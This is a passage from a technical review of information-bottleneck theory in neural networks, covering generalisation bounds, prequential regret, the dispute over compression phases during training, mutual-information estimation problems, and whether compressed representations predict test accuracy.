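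Two rules with the same mutual information can differ greatly on this measure. Let X be a number between 0 and 1, and let the network predict label 1 whenever X is above some threshold. A threshold can split 100,000 points in only 100,001 ways, so 16.6 bits are enough to describe all the predictions. With n = 50,000, the bound on the gap is 0.02. The memorising encoder also has 1 bit of mutual information on its training set, but describing its predictions takes about three-quarters of a bit per training example, or 37,500 bits, which makes the bound vacuous. Mutual information is measured per input, so it does not reflect whether the same simple rule handles all the inputs.

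For representations, Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that the expected gap is at most

2 · √( (2R + K + 2) / n ) + ε

where K is the number of classes and R is now the description length of the 2n representations. The code may be approximate. In that case R is the length for a coarsened encoder, and ε covers the resulting change in the gap. The inequality holds for any decoder, even one trained on the same data.

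The bound is still useful only when R is very small. With ten classes and 50,000 examples, it is below 1 only if R is less than about 6,200 nats, or 0.06 nats per representation. For VIB with its standard normal prior, R is the sum of the penalties over all 2n examples. A network with a penalty of 10 bits per image, at the low end of the range that works best on MNIST, has a bound above 10. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for ordinary VIB at the settings where VIB works best.

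A better prior can make the description much shorter. The theorem allows the prior to depend on the data, including the labels, as long as exchanging training and new examples of the same class leaves it unchanged. If the representations of each class form a few clusters, a prior centred on those clusters leaves little to describe. Sefidgaran and colleagues used this idea in a version of VIB. It gives each class several Gaussian priors (five in the experiment) and updates their means and variances with a moving average after every training step. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional encoder and a linear decoder, accuracy was about 2.5% better than with VIB's fixed prior, and the generalisation gap was smaller by a similar amount.

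This penalty is modelled on the theorem but does not fully satisfy its conditions. The theorem requires a prior that depends equally on training and new examples, but only the training examples are available during training. Sefidgaran and colleagues describe the moving average as a partial substitute for the missing examples. They also acknowledge that giving each class its own prior makes the method similar to CEB. A comparison with VIB alone therefore does not show how much of the improvement comes from the method's new components.

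In *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025) give a bound of order R/n, instead of √(R/n), for networks that make no training errors. For R = 500 nats and 50,000 examples, this reduces the leading term from 0.1 to 0.01. They also show that when the encoder's outputs are Gaussian, the prior that minimises description length on the training data is a mixture of Gaussians, and they learn such a mixture for each class while the network trains. Each component moves towards the representations it matches best, by a rule that resembles the attention mechanism in language models. They report better results than with VIB or their earlier method on four image datasets, using a small convolutional network and a larger residual network as encoders. *Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint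 Latent Space Structuring* (2025) extends the mixture to several views of the same object, where a separate prior for each view would penalise shared information too heavily.

### Prequential regret

Encoder complexity is hard to measure, because it involves the joint distribution of millions of weights and every possible training set. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, replace it with something easier to bound. If θ is the list of the encoder's weights, stored to finite precision, then

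I(φ;S) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(θ) ≤ average number of bits needed to write down θ

An encoder whose weights fit in a short file therefore has low complexity, which connects the corrected bottleneck bound to description length. Writing the weights out in full does not give a useful bound, because a million 32-bit weights take 32 million bits, or 640 bits for each of 50,000 training examples.

Yang and colleagues use a coding scheme that does not encode the weights. They suppose that a sender has the training labels and a receiver has only the inputs, and that both know the architecture, the initial weights and the training procedure. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. For the first block neither side has a trained network, so the sender encodes each label as if all classes were equally likely. Both then train on that block and use the network's predictions to encode the next one, repeating this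 until all the labels are sent. The receiver can then reproduce the final network. The prequential regret is the total number of bits sent minus the number needed to encode the same labels with the final network.

For example, suppose 1,000 labels from ten classes arrive in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 3.32 bits per label, or 332 bits. If the network then predicts well enough to need 2 bits per label for the second block and 1 for the third, those blocks take 600 bits each, for a total of 1,532 bits. If the final network needs only 50 bits for all 1,000 labels, the regret is 1,482 bits. A network that could only memorise would need 3.32 bits for every label when it first arrived, and its regret would be close to 3,300 bits.

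Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights given the training inputs. One condition is that the final network assigns the training labels at least as much probability as they would have given only the inputs and the final weights. Nobody can check this condition directly for a real network. It fails when a network underfits and also under strong memorisation, where a guarantee matters most. The regret also leaves out what the weights reveal about the inputs, which I(φ;S) includes. A low regret therefore doesn't guarantee that the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues is small.

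Yang and colleagues' own guarantee for new data is vacuous. It builds on a 2003 theorem by Blum and Langford, and to apply it they must include in the description which examples formed the training set. The resulting bound rules out only outcomes less likely than one particular split into training and test examples. No possible outcome is that unlikely, so for deterministic training the bound permits a test error of 100% however small the regret is. The version for random training also counts the information needed to specify the split.

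The regret does much better as a measurement. Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes, weight decay and dropout, and computed the regret over 40 blocks of increasing size. Its correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in error rate. An estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error rate. The best version of Kawaguchi and colleagues' combined measure, on a matching set of networks, reached 0.85 and 0.76 respectively. On CIFAR-100, with 99 networks, the regret's correlations were also above 0.9. Three badly underfitted networks had a negative regret, which cannot bound any description length.

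The high correlations are less surprising because the regret partly measures the generalisation gap it predicts. Each block is new to the network that encodes it, so the prequential cost is a sum of losses on held-out data. Subtracting the final training loss gives the regret, which closely resembles a generalisation gap averaged over smaller training sets. Computing the regret needs no separate test set, but it requires training in 40 stages, and one cannot simply add the regret to the loss and minimise it.

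### Penalising information in the weights

The complexity term suggests a different penalty. Zaidi and colleagues review results that bound the gap by the mutual information between the training set S and everything the algorithm outputs. For a whole network W and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the expected gap is √(I(W;S)/(2n)), with the information in nats. This bound doesn't include I(X;Z), but it does account for the memorising encoder, because the encoder's table has to be stored in the weights, which raises I(W;S). Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues call limiting I(W;S) compressing the model, as opposed to compressing the input, and warn that some papers use the name "information bottleneck" for both.

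A trainable version can follow VIB closely. The network draws each weight from a Gaussian with a learned mean w and standard deviation σ, rather than adding noise to the representation. The penalty is the divergence of the weight distribution from a fixed prior, and its average over training sets is an upper bound on I(W;S). With a standard normal prior, the penalty for each weight has the same formula as VIB's penalty for one dimension, with w in place of μ. The w² term is ordinary weight decay, and the −ln σ² term discourages storing a weight more precisely than the data justify. The penalty is summed over all the weights once, whereas VIB applies a penalty for every example.

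The information that the weights hold about the training set, I(W;S), can be infinite when training is deterministic and the weights are continuous, just as I(X;Z) can in a network without noise. Sefidgaran and colleagues doubt that bounds on model complexity make good regularisers, because a training run produces one set of weights and the bound depends on their whole distribution. Adding noise to the weights provides a distribution, but a fixed prior may be far from it in a network with millions of weights, and then the penalty greatly overstates I(W;S).

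## Do networks compress during ordinary training, and can it be measured?

A penalty on I(X;Z) is less useful if ordinary training already discards superfluous information. It is hard to tell whether training does this, because the exact I(X;Z) in a network without noise is usually infinite or constant, so it cannot fall. Every reported fall is in a substitute measure, which the experimenter makes finite by rounding the representation, adding noise to it or redefining the quantity. Some substitutes fall in some networks, usually because examples of the same class move closer together. Whether a substitute falls depends on the activation function, the layer and which substitute is used.

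### How binning turns saturation into compression

Saxe and colleagues use a model with one hidden unit to explain the fall in mutual information in the 2017 experiment, which used tanh units and 30 bins. The input X is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the unit computes tanh(wX) for some weight w, and the experimenter records only the bin that the output falls in. Since X determines the bin, the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the bin, which can be calculated exactly.

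When w is small, the outputs stay near zero and occupy a few central bins. As w grows, they spread over all 30 bins and the entropy rises. When w is large, the unit saturates, so most outputs are close enough to −1 or 1 to land in one of the two end bins. The entropy then falls towards 1 bit because the two bins are equally likely. A ReLU unit is flat only for negative inputs, so half of its outputs are zero, but the other half spread over more bins as w grows. The table gives the information in bits for bins of width 1/15, with the ReLU unit's zeros in a separate bin.

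| Weight w | Binned tanh unit | Binned ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

Without the bins, both units carry infinite information about X at every weight in the table.

Training usually starts from small weights, which grow until many tanh units saturate, so the binned estimate of I(X;Z) rises and then falls. Saturation also shrinks the gradients, which could also explain why the second phase of the 2017 runs was slow. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed that slowness to random drift of the weights.

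The network does not use the bins in its computation, so it is unclear why information measured with them should predict generalisation. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalise identically, but differ in measured information. For example, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every prediction unchanged but spreads the representation between the two layers over more bins.

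### ReLU networks, linear networks and full batches

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the 2017 result with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU and estimated I(X;Z) using 100 bins between the lowest and highest activity. I(X;Z) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still generalised well. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks on MNIST, using a kernel density estimator instead of bins. This estimator treats the representations as a mixture of Gaussians. In the ReLU network, only the last layer compressed, and its sigmoid units saturate on both sides, as tanh units do.

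In linear networks, I(X;Z) can be calculated exactly because Gaussian inputs remain Gaussian at every layer. Saxe and colleagues trained such networks on labels from a random linear rule plus noise. To make I(X;Z) finite, they assumed a fixed amount of noise in the representation, but only when measuring it. I(X;Z) did not fall, whether the network generalised well or overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns, however, compressed strongly and still overfitted somewhat. Networks can therefore generalise well or overfit, both with and without compression.

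| | Generalises well | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z) falls | Tanh network, original setting | Tanh network, 30% of the patterns |
| I(X;Z) does not fall | ReLU network; some linear networks | Other linear networks |

These small networks are enough to refute the general claim that compression is necessary or sufficient for generalisation, but they don't show whether compression helps in the networks where it occurs.

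When Saxe and colleagues trained on full batches, which removes gradient noise, tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and ReLU networks did not compress with or without the noise. The switch from consistent to noisy gradients, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had linked to the start of compression, appeared even in networks that never compressed. Saxe and colleagues also point out that random drift spreads the weights across many training runs, whereas H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about an input for one network with one set of weights, so there's no general reason for the drift to raise H(X|Z).

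Saxe and colleagues also trained a linear network with 100 inputs, of which 30 helped to determine the label and 70 were noise. Total I(X;Z) never went through a compression phase, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while the network was still learning from the other 30. A network can therefore discard irrelevant information during fitting, and a plot of total I(X;Z) would not show this.

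### The reply

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the public forum OpenReview while the critique was still under review. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, quote the reply's central complaint: "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". The reply also gave an example of a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues then added the kernel density estimator and one based on nearest-neighbour distances, and still found no compression phase in their ReLU networks. In 2019 Noshad and colleagues, using another estimator, found both phases in the disputed ReLU example.

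Further studies did not settle whether networks compress during ordinary training. Lorenzen and colleagues, following a 2020 review by Bernhard Geiger, list six studies that observed a compression phase, six that did not and nine with mixed results. One of the nine, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), adapts the bins to the network's activity. This makes the result less sensitive to a bad choice of bins, but it is still an estimate because the bins are not part of the network itself.

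In the 2019 version of their paper, Saxe and colleagues argue that a more accurate estimator would not be enough to settle the dispute. If the true I(X;Z) is infinite, an estimator has no finite value to approach, and the path on the information plane largely reflects whatever assumption made the number finite. This argument is stronger than the ReLU experiments alone because it applies equally to studies that find compression and studies that don't. The solution is to change the network so that I(X;Z) is finite and depends on the weights.

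### Injected noise: the fall tracks clustering

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, add Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, in training and in use. A little noise barely affects accuracy. On MNIST, a convolutional network made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 86 with 0.2.

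They use a single tanh unit to show what changes I(X;Z). The unit receives one of four equally likely inputs: −3, −1 and 1, which share a label, and 3, which has the other. If the weight is zero, all four outputs coincide and the information is zero. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and the information reaches 2 bits when they are far enough apart to be distinguished despite the noise. The three outputs with the same label then reach the flat end of tanh one after another and merge. The information drops to 1.5 bits when two have merged completely and to 0.81 bits when all three have.

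The same thing happened on the 2017 task. With a noise level of 0.005, the information in the fifth layer rose until about epoch 28 and began to fall around epoch 80, when the representations started to form clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues then added a regulariser that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops most units from saturating. The clusters and the fall disappeared, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. The first network's test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200, while two of its layers were compressing, but the regularised network's test loss did not rise. The regularised network generalised well without compression, though one pair of networks isn't enough to show that compression does harm.

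Clustering can also happen without saturation. A linear version of the network projected the data into fewer dimensions, where several clusters formed, so it also lost information, unlike the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. Goldfeld and colleagues also built a two-unit example with leaky ReLU, which never saturates, and found that inputs clustered and the information fell. Their ReLU version of the full network showed almost no compression. Many of its outputs gathered at zero, but the positive ones kept spreading out, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

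Even in a noisy network, measured compression depends on the noise level. With noise of 0.01 instead of 0.005, the tanh network's mutual information with the input fell only very slightly during training, although its units still saturated and its representations clustered. Heavier noise already blurs neighbouring points together, so tightening a cluster removes little further information.

Binned entropy falls as representations cluster, because clustered representations occupy fewer bins than spread-out ones. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiments on noise-free networks had measured this clustering. In the terms used here, the 2017 networks did undergo geometric compression, but that is different from losing information about the input.

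### Exact values in quantised networks

Lorenzen and colleagues make I(X;Z) finite by limiting the network's precision. During training, each forward pass rounds every activation to one of 256 levels and sends only the rounded value to the next layer. The rounding is therefore part of the network's computation, whereas earlier studies binned the activations afterwards. The mutual information can then be calculated exactly on the 4,096 patterns of the 2017 task. The table shows the average of 50 runs.

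| Layer | Tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Fitting, then compression | Fitting, then compression |
| Last hidden layer | Fitting and compression | Fitting, then a slight further rise in I(X;Z) |
| Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant | Fitting, with little or no compression |

This supports part of each side's case, because the fall in the tanh network is not just a by-product of binning, and the ReLU network's hidden layers do not compress.

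The exact values are informative only in very narrow networks. Three units with 256 levels each have about 17 million possible states, so they can give all 4,096 patterns different representations, and I(X;Z) then stays at its maximum of 12 bits. On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues saw small compression phases in the ReLU layers of a network that narrowed to two units, but its accuracy was only about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but their I(X;Z) stayed at its maximum in all but the last layer. Using 16 levels instead of 256 made more layers of the small tanh and ReLU networks distinguishable, but those networks fitted the data less well.

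They also repeated the older measurements with 30, 100 and 256 bins. With 30 bins, the ReLU network's measured label information was higher in a later layer than in an earlier one, which the data processing inequality forbids. The inequality is therefore a useful check on any published information plane.

### The sampling limit

A plug-in estimate treats the observed frequencies of the rounded representations of N examples as their true probabilities. N examples can produce at most N different values, so the estimated entropy, and with it the estimate of I(X;Z), cannot exceed log₂ N, which is 13.3 bits for 10,000 examples. Goldfeld and colleagues reached this limit with their noise-free MNIST network, where the estimate was about 13.3 bits in every layer at every epoch, even with only two bins per unit.

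If the N examples are the entire population, as in the 4,096-pattern task, the ceiling is H(X) and there is no sampling error. If they are a sample from a larger population, the estimate is too low whenever the layer has many possible states. The next table assumes 10,000 examples and a layer of on/off units in which every pattern is equally likely.

| Units | Possible patterns | Examples per pattern | True entropy in bits | Expected estimate |
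|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 313 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 1.2 | 13 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.15 | 16 | 13.1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.01 | 20 | 13.3 |

With 10,000 examples, the estimate is reliable only up to about ten binary units, a limit that also applies to the 2026 study of binary networks. With more units, a flat estimate doesn't show whether the network compressed, because the estimate would drop by less than 0.2 bits even if the true information fell from 20 bits to 16.

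A better estimator helps but cannot remove the problem. For networks with injected noise, Goldfeld and colleagues' estimator has a guaranteed error bound, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer. Guaranteeing an error within a tenth of the range on their plots would have taken 4 billion samples, even though the layers had at most ten units. They used 4 million, after checking that adding more made no difference.

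### Synergy in place of I(X;Z)

The synergy-based quantity that Westphal and colleagues put in place of I(X;Z) is, for an input with k features,

(1/2k) Σᵢ [ I(X₋ᵢ; Q) + I(Xᵢ; Q) ]

where Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Q is the network's output, reweighted towards outputs that occur with the correct label more often than chance would produce. This complexity term is low if neither a single feature nor the remaining features reveal much about the output, so that only all of them together determine it.

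An example where X is two coin flips shows how this differs from ordinary mutual information. If Q is the first flip, I(X;Q) is 1 bit and the complexity is 0.5. If Q records whether the two flips differ, I(X;Q) is again 1 bit, but the complexity is zero because neither flip alone reveals anything about Q. This term can therefore fall without the network discarding any information about its input, if the output comes to depend on features in combination.

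The term fell in the small networks described earlier and also in residual networks of 20 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10, where the standard I(X;Z) showed little or no compression. It is misleading to say that Westphal and colleagues found the missing compression in ReLU networks, because their own plots show that I(X;Z) does not fall there.

The new term has some of the same difficulties as the older ones. Westphal and colleagues estimate it by binning, and for CIFAR-10 they first reduce each image to 50 numbers. Even with only two bins per number, the 49 that remain after leaving one out have more than 500 trillion combinations. A plug-in estimate from tens of thousands of images would put nearly every image in its own cell, and the estimate of I(X₋ᵢ;Q) would then equal the entropy of Q. They do report that a second estimation method reproduces their results.

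They also prove that their objective is an upper bound on the original one if the network fits its training labels perfectly. But the output of such a network equals the label, so on the training set the complexity term depends only on the data. It would have the same value whether the network had learned the rule or memorised the answers.

Their evidence on generalisation uses a different measure, which is how far a network's predictions depend on the interaction between an image and the random cropping and flipping applied to it in training. Across residual networks of eight depths, this measure had a correlation of −0.79 with the generalisation gap. This result provides little evidence about whether a fall in the complexity term makes a network generalise.

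### Soft bins and short contexts in language models

Ordinary binning is impractical for a large language model, and so is exact calculation. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 has 64 layers, each with 5,120 values for every token. Conklin and colleagues use a soft form of binning that needs much less memory:

1. Scale each token's representation to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
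2. Draw 100 reference points at random on the sphere of possible directions.
3. Divide each representation among the reference points, giving nearer points larger shares.
4. Average the shares over all the tokens in 10,000 samples of text, and compute the entropy of the result.
5. Do the same separately for each group of tokens with the same input label, average these entropies weighted by how common each label is, and subtract that average from the first entropy.
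6. Average over the layers, and divide by the largest possible entropy to get a score between 0 and 1.

The input label in step 5 should ideally be the whole preceding text, up to 512 tokens. Nearly every such text occurs only once, which is too few to estimate an entropy for each. Conklin and colleagues therefore use only the current token, or the last two, three or four tokens, and treat the text that follows in the same way to estimate I(Y;Z).

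The saturation objection mostly fails here. The method ignores the length of representation vectors, so growth in length cannot by itself push tokens into the end bins. The log₂ N ceiling isn't a problem for single tokens either, since there are only 100 reference points and up to 5 million tokens. Groups of four tokens are often too rare, however, and the paper calls those estimates noisy. The rise and fall in the 7-billion-parameter model also appeared with 50 reference points and on two other datasets, so the choice of settings is unlikely to explain it.

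The clustering objection does apply. A hundred points can register at most 6.6 bits per layer, and the highest score for current-token information in any finished model was 0.15, or about 1 bit. The model doesn't round its representations to 100 directions, so later layers can still use the finer detail. A falling score therefore shows that the directions for different tokens have become harder to tell apart at a coarse resolution, which is again geometric compression.

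Measuring information only about short contexts creates a problem that the earlier studies did not have. Early in training, a model might represent the word "bank" the same way everywhere, and later represent it differently in texts about rivers and texts about money. The representations of "bank" are then more scattered, so the measured information about the current token can fall even though the model retains more about the whole input. The study also found that in better models a smaller share of the information was about the current token and a larger share was about the tokens just before it, which fits this account. The fall also appeared with contexts of three and four tokens, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but the method cannot measure information about anything further back. The evidence therefore supports a change in what the representations encode more clearly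 than it supports a loss of information about the input.

The claim that the models approach optimal compression is weaker still. Conklin and colleagues could not compute the curve of best trade-offs for the largest vocabularies, so they used the straight line I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z) instead. They acknowledge that the true curve may lie below this line. It generally does when the input leaves the label uncertain, and a single token leaves the text that follows it uncertain. A model's distance from the line therefore doesn't measure its distance from the optimum.

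Model size alone does not explain the two-phase pattern. Like the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model did not approach the line. In the Pythia family the order was reversed, with the 1.4-billion-parameter model expanding and then compressing, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model had seen too little data to finish the first phase, and that the smaller OLMo2 model had more data than it could compress. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and testing them would require varying model size and data separately.

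The study's strongest correlation with benchmark scores, 0.76 across 47 models, was for preference information, which is how much a representation reveals about whether an answer is the one that raters preferred. The correlation for the compression ratio was 0.52, as given earlier. In the Llama family, post-training raised preference information but hardly changed I(X;Z), and preference information predicted how well models follow instructions (a correlation of 0.39), while the compression ratio did not (0.07).

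## Do more compressed representations give better test accuracy?

More compressed representations do not generally give better test accuracy. Among trained networks, a lower I(X;Z) often goes with a smaller generalisation gap, but it can also go with lower test accuracy, because a network that has learned little from its training set can perform about equally badly on training and test data. Most of the evidence is correlations across networks that differ in several ways at once, and their sign depends on which networks the experimenters include.

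### Small networks with the information held steady

If compression alone determined the generalisation gap, networks with the same I(X;Z) would have similar gaps. Kawaguchi and colleagues, in whose theory the encoder's dependence on its training set also matters, tested this on a toy task. They trained networks on only 50 points to sort points on a plane into five classes. The last hidden layer was noisy, and training minimised the cross-entropy while holding an estimate of I(X;Z) at 1.5 nats, about half the level that unconstrained networks reached. The program adjusted β at every step, raising it when the estimate was above the target and lowering it when the estimate was below.

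The 216 models varied in width, weight decay, training sample and random seed. Kawaguchi and colleagues discarded 36 models whose training accuracy was below 85%. For the other 180, they computed Pearson correlations between several measures and the gap in loss. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

| Measure | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.03 |
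| Encoder complexity | 0.02 |
| I(X;Z) | 0.37 |
| I(X;Z\|Y) | 0.38 |
| I(X;Z) plus rescaled encoder complexity | 0.39 |
| I(X;Z\|Y) plus rescaled encoder complexity | 0.41 |

I(X;Z) was held constant only according to one estimate on the 50 training points. The table uses an upper bound computed on 500 fresh points, where the networks still differed, so a correlation was possible. The correlation depends a good deal on the estimate and the points used. With the kind of estimate used for the constraint, it was 0.29 on the fresh points and −0.10 on the training points.

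Adding encoder complexity to I(X;Z|Y) improves the correlation only slightly, and only after rescaling. Kawaguchi and colleagues multiplied the complexity estimates by a constant so that their average matched that of I(X;Z|Y). Without this step, the complexity term dominates the sum, whose correlation drops to 0.02. Rescaling is defensible because different methods produced the two estimates, but the theorem adds the two quantities without rescaling. The result therefore gives some support to the idea that both quantities matter, but little support to the exact formula.

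A further experiment on the same task is more relevant to regularisation because it trained some of the networks with a bottleneck penalty. It used networks without noise and measured I(X;Z) by binning. The correlation between I(X;Z) and the gap was 0.30 among networks trained without the penalty and −0.04 among those trained with it. Measured information stopped predicting the gap when training directly reduced that information, so a correlation found in ordinary networks may not predict the effect of a penalty.

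### 540 image classifiers

Kawaguchi and colleagues also trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10 without any penalty, using 15,000 images for each. The networks differed in depth, weight decay, batch size, training sample and seed. They added noise to the representations only when measuring them, to make the information finite.

The best combination of I(X;Z|Y) and encoder complexity had a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of values, of 0.86 with the gap in loss. I(X;Z) alone, averaged over five layers, reached 0.85. The Pearson correlation was 0.85 for the combined measure and 0.21 for I(X;Z) alone, but I(X;Z) alone also reached 0.85 with a different rule for setting the noise and the smallest value over the layers instead of the average. So how the information is measured matters at least as much as whether encoder complexity is added.

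These high correlations could arise mainly because I(X;Z) indicates how far training has progressed, which would make them weaker evidence for compression. Training accuracy in these networks ranged from 54% to 100%, and training loss alone had a Spearman correlation of −0.81 with the gap, so networks that fitted their training images better tended to have larger gaps. A network that has fitted 15,000 images closely probably also retains more information about them.

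Across these 540 networks, the gap in loss had a correlation of −0.46 with test error, so networks with smaller gaps tended to make more mistakes on new images. The gap's correlation with test loss was 0.70, probably because networks that fit their training data closely are more confident and so have a higher loss on each mistake.

### Binary networks

Mutual information is easier to measure in networks whose units are either on or off, because it is finite without added noise. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* reports on 375 such networks, from 125 configurations trained three times each. The tasks were MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the 12-bit patterns from the 2017 experiment. Only the fully connected hidden layers had on/off outputs, while the weights and any convolutional layers kept full precision. Many configurations differed only in weight decay. The paper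 restricts its analysis almost entirely to layers of at most ten units, to avoid estimates that saturate at log₂ N.

Most experiments showed compression, with I(X;Z) ending at least a quarter below its peak. In the plotted runs, I(X;Z) peaked in the first epoch, without the usual initial rise, because random starting weights scatter the inputs over many on/off patterns. In one MNIST network, I(X;Z) for the last hidden layer ended only slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which is about one pattern per digit.

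The table gives the study's Spearman correlations between I(X;Z) and validation accuracy, both averaged over the last 50 epochs, for the last hidden layer on the three image datasets. A positive value means that more compressed networks tended to be less accurate.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 units | −0.76 | −0.36 | – |
| LeNet5, a small convolutional network | −0.57 | −0.29 (not significant) | −0.64 |
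| LeNet5 with narrower layers | – | – | −0.26 (not significant) |
| LeNet5 with various layer widths | – | – | 0.49 |
| Layers of 50, 10 and 10 units | 0.38 | 0.77 | – |
| Bottleneck: one narrow layer near the end | 0.68 | 0.86 | – |
| Hourglass: one narrow layer in the middle | 0.78 | 0.60 | – |

On the 12-bit patterns, all four hidden layers had positive correlations, between 0.50 and 0.60. Across all layers, 12 of the 19 correlations were significantly positive, four were significantly negative and three were not significant. Two of the positive correlations come from layers of eight and ten units on the 12-bit task, and these layers are too wide for a reliable estimate from about 800 patterns. Without them, ten of 17 correlations are significantly positive.

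The majority is less decisive than it looks. Several of the correlations come from different layers of the same networks, so they are not independent. Four others are close to inevitable, because the bottleneck and hourglass networks have a layer of between two and ten units, and all later layers depend on it. A layer of two on/off units can produce only four patterns, so it passes on at most 2 bits, and the network can't classify more than about 40% of images correctly when there are ten equally common classes. The layer is too small for the task, which causes both the low information and the low accuracy. These results show that a representation can be too compressed, which is already accepted.

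The negative correlations also need careful interpretation. In the MNIST network with a first layer of 1,024 units, stronger weight decay lowered accuracy, as expected from too much regularisation, but it raised I(X;Z), so the most compressed networks in that group were the least regularised. The experimenters call this surprising and leave it for future work.

### Underfitting loses information too

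A representation can lose information because the network discards irrelevant detail, or because it fails to learn what matters. Both lower I(X;Z), but they have opposite effects on accuracy. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* offers this as a partial explanation for its mixed results.

An invented example shows how much the choice of networks can matter. Suppose an experimenter trains seven networks with increasing regularisation.

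| Regularisation | I(X;Z) in bits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 79% |
| 1 | 8 | 84% |
| 2 | 7 | 87% |
| 3 | 6 | 88% |
| 4 | 5 | 86% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 6 | 3 | 70% |

The best network has 6 bits, but the Spearman correlation between information and accuracy does not show this. The correlation is −1 over the first four networks, where compression looks entirely beneficial, and +1 over the last four, where it looks entirely harmful. Over all seven it is 0.21, which suggests that compression hardly matters. Alemi and colleagues also found that accuracy rose and then fell as they varied β on MNIST.

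The example also doesn't show that I(X;Z) affects accuracy. Weight decay is a confounder because it changes the weights, which affect both I(X;Z) and accuracy. The two would therefore be correlated across a range of weight decays even if changing I(X;Z) on its own had no effect on accuracy.

Comparing networks that fit their training data equally well removes part of the problem and can reverse the conclusion. In *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022) studied infinitely wide networks, a mathematical limit in which upper and lower bounds on I(X;Z) can be computed. They trained one such network on 1,000 satellite photographs of two kinds of land, first with the real labels and then with random ones. The table uses their lower bound on I(X;Z).

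| Regularisation | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | I(X;Z) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Real | 97.9% | 98.7% | 4.87 |
| 0.1 | Random | 71.3% | 50.0% | 3.68 |
| 0.001 | Real | 100% | 97.5% | 5.78 |
| 0.001 | Random | 100% | 50.0% | 6.37 |

The network trained on random labels learned nothing useful, yet with the stronger regularisation it has the lower I(X;Z), because it memorised only some of its labels. With the weaker regularisation, both networks fit every training example, and the one trained on random labels has the higher I(X;Z), as the compression view predicts.

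Galloway and colleagues also studied larger sets of networks that made no training errors, on two-class tasks from five image datasets. They scored each network with the bound that Shwartz-Ziv and co-authors conjectured in 2019, which rises with I(X;Z) and falls with the number of training examples. Higher scores were weakly associated with larger generalisation gaps on all five datasets. Kendall's correlation, which is based on how often the score and the gap rank a pair of networks in the same order, ranged from 0.19 on CIFAR-10 to 0.39 on Fashion MNIST. This means the score ranked about 60% to 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

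Even this probably overstates the role of compression. The number of training examples varied from 250 to 2,000, and more examples both lower the score and tend to shrink the gap, so some of the correlation may come from sample size alone. Another experiment fixed the number of examples for each dataset but let training accuracy vary, and there training accuracy typically predicted the gap better than the score did.

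### Tight clusters and low information

Measured compression in ordinary networks often reflects clustering, so it is tempting to treat tight class clusters and low mutual information as two signs of the same thing. The toy model described earlier shows why they can come apart. If the scatter within each class has standard deviation s and the added noise has standard deviation σ, the superfluous information in two dimensions is

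I(X;Z|Y) = log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

The researchers who proposed the model measure clustering by dividing the variance within classes by the squared distance between class centres. A low ratio means tight, well-separated clusters. For two classes whose centres are 2 units apart, the ratio is (s² + σ²)/2.

| Scatter s | Noise σ | I(X;Z\|Y) in bits | Looseness of the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 6.7 | 0.005 |
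| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The encoder with the tightest clusters carries the most superfluous information, because there is too little noise to hide the differences between members of a cluster. The last encoder carries almost none, but its clusters are loose. The two middle encoders carry the same amount, although one has clusters a hundred times looser than the other.

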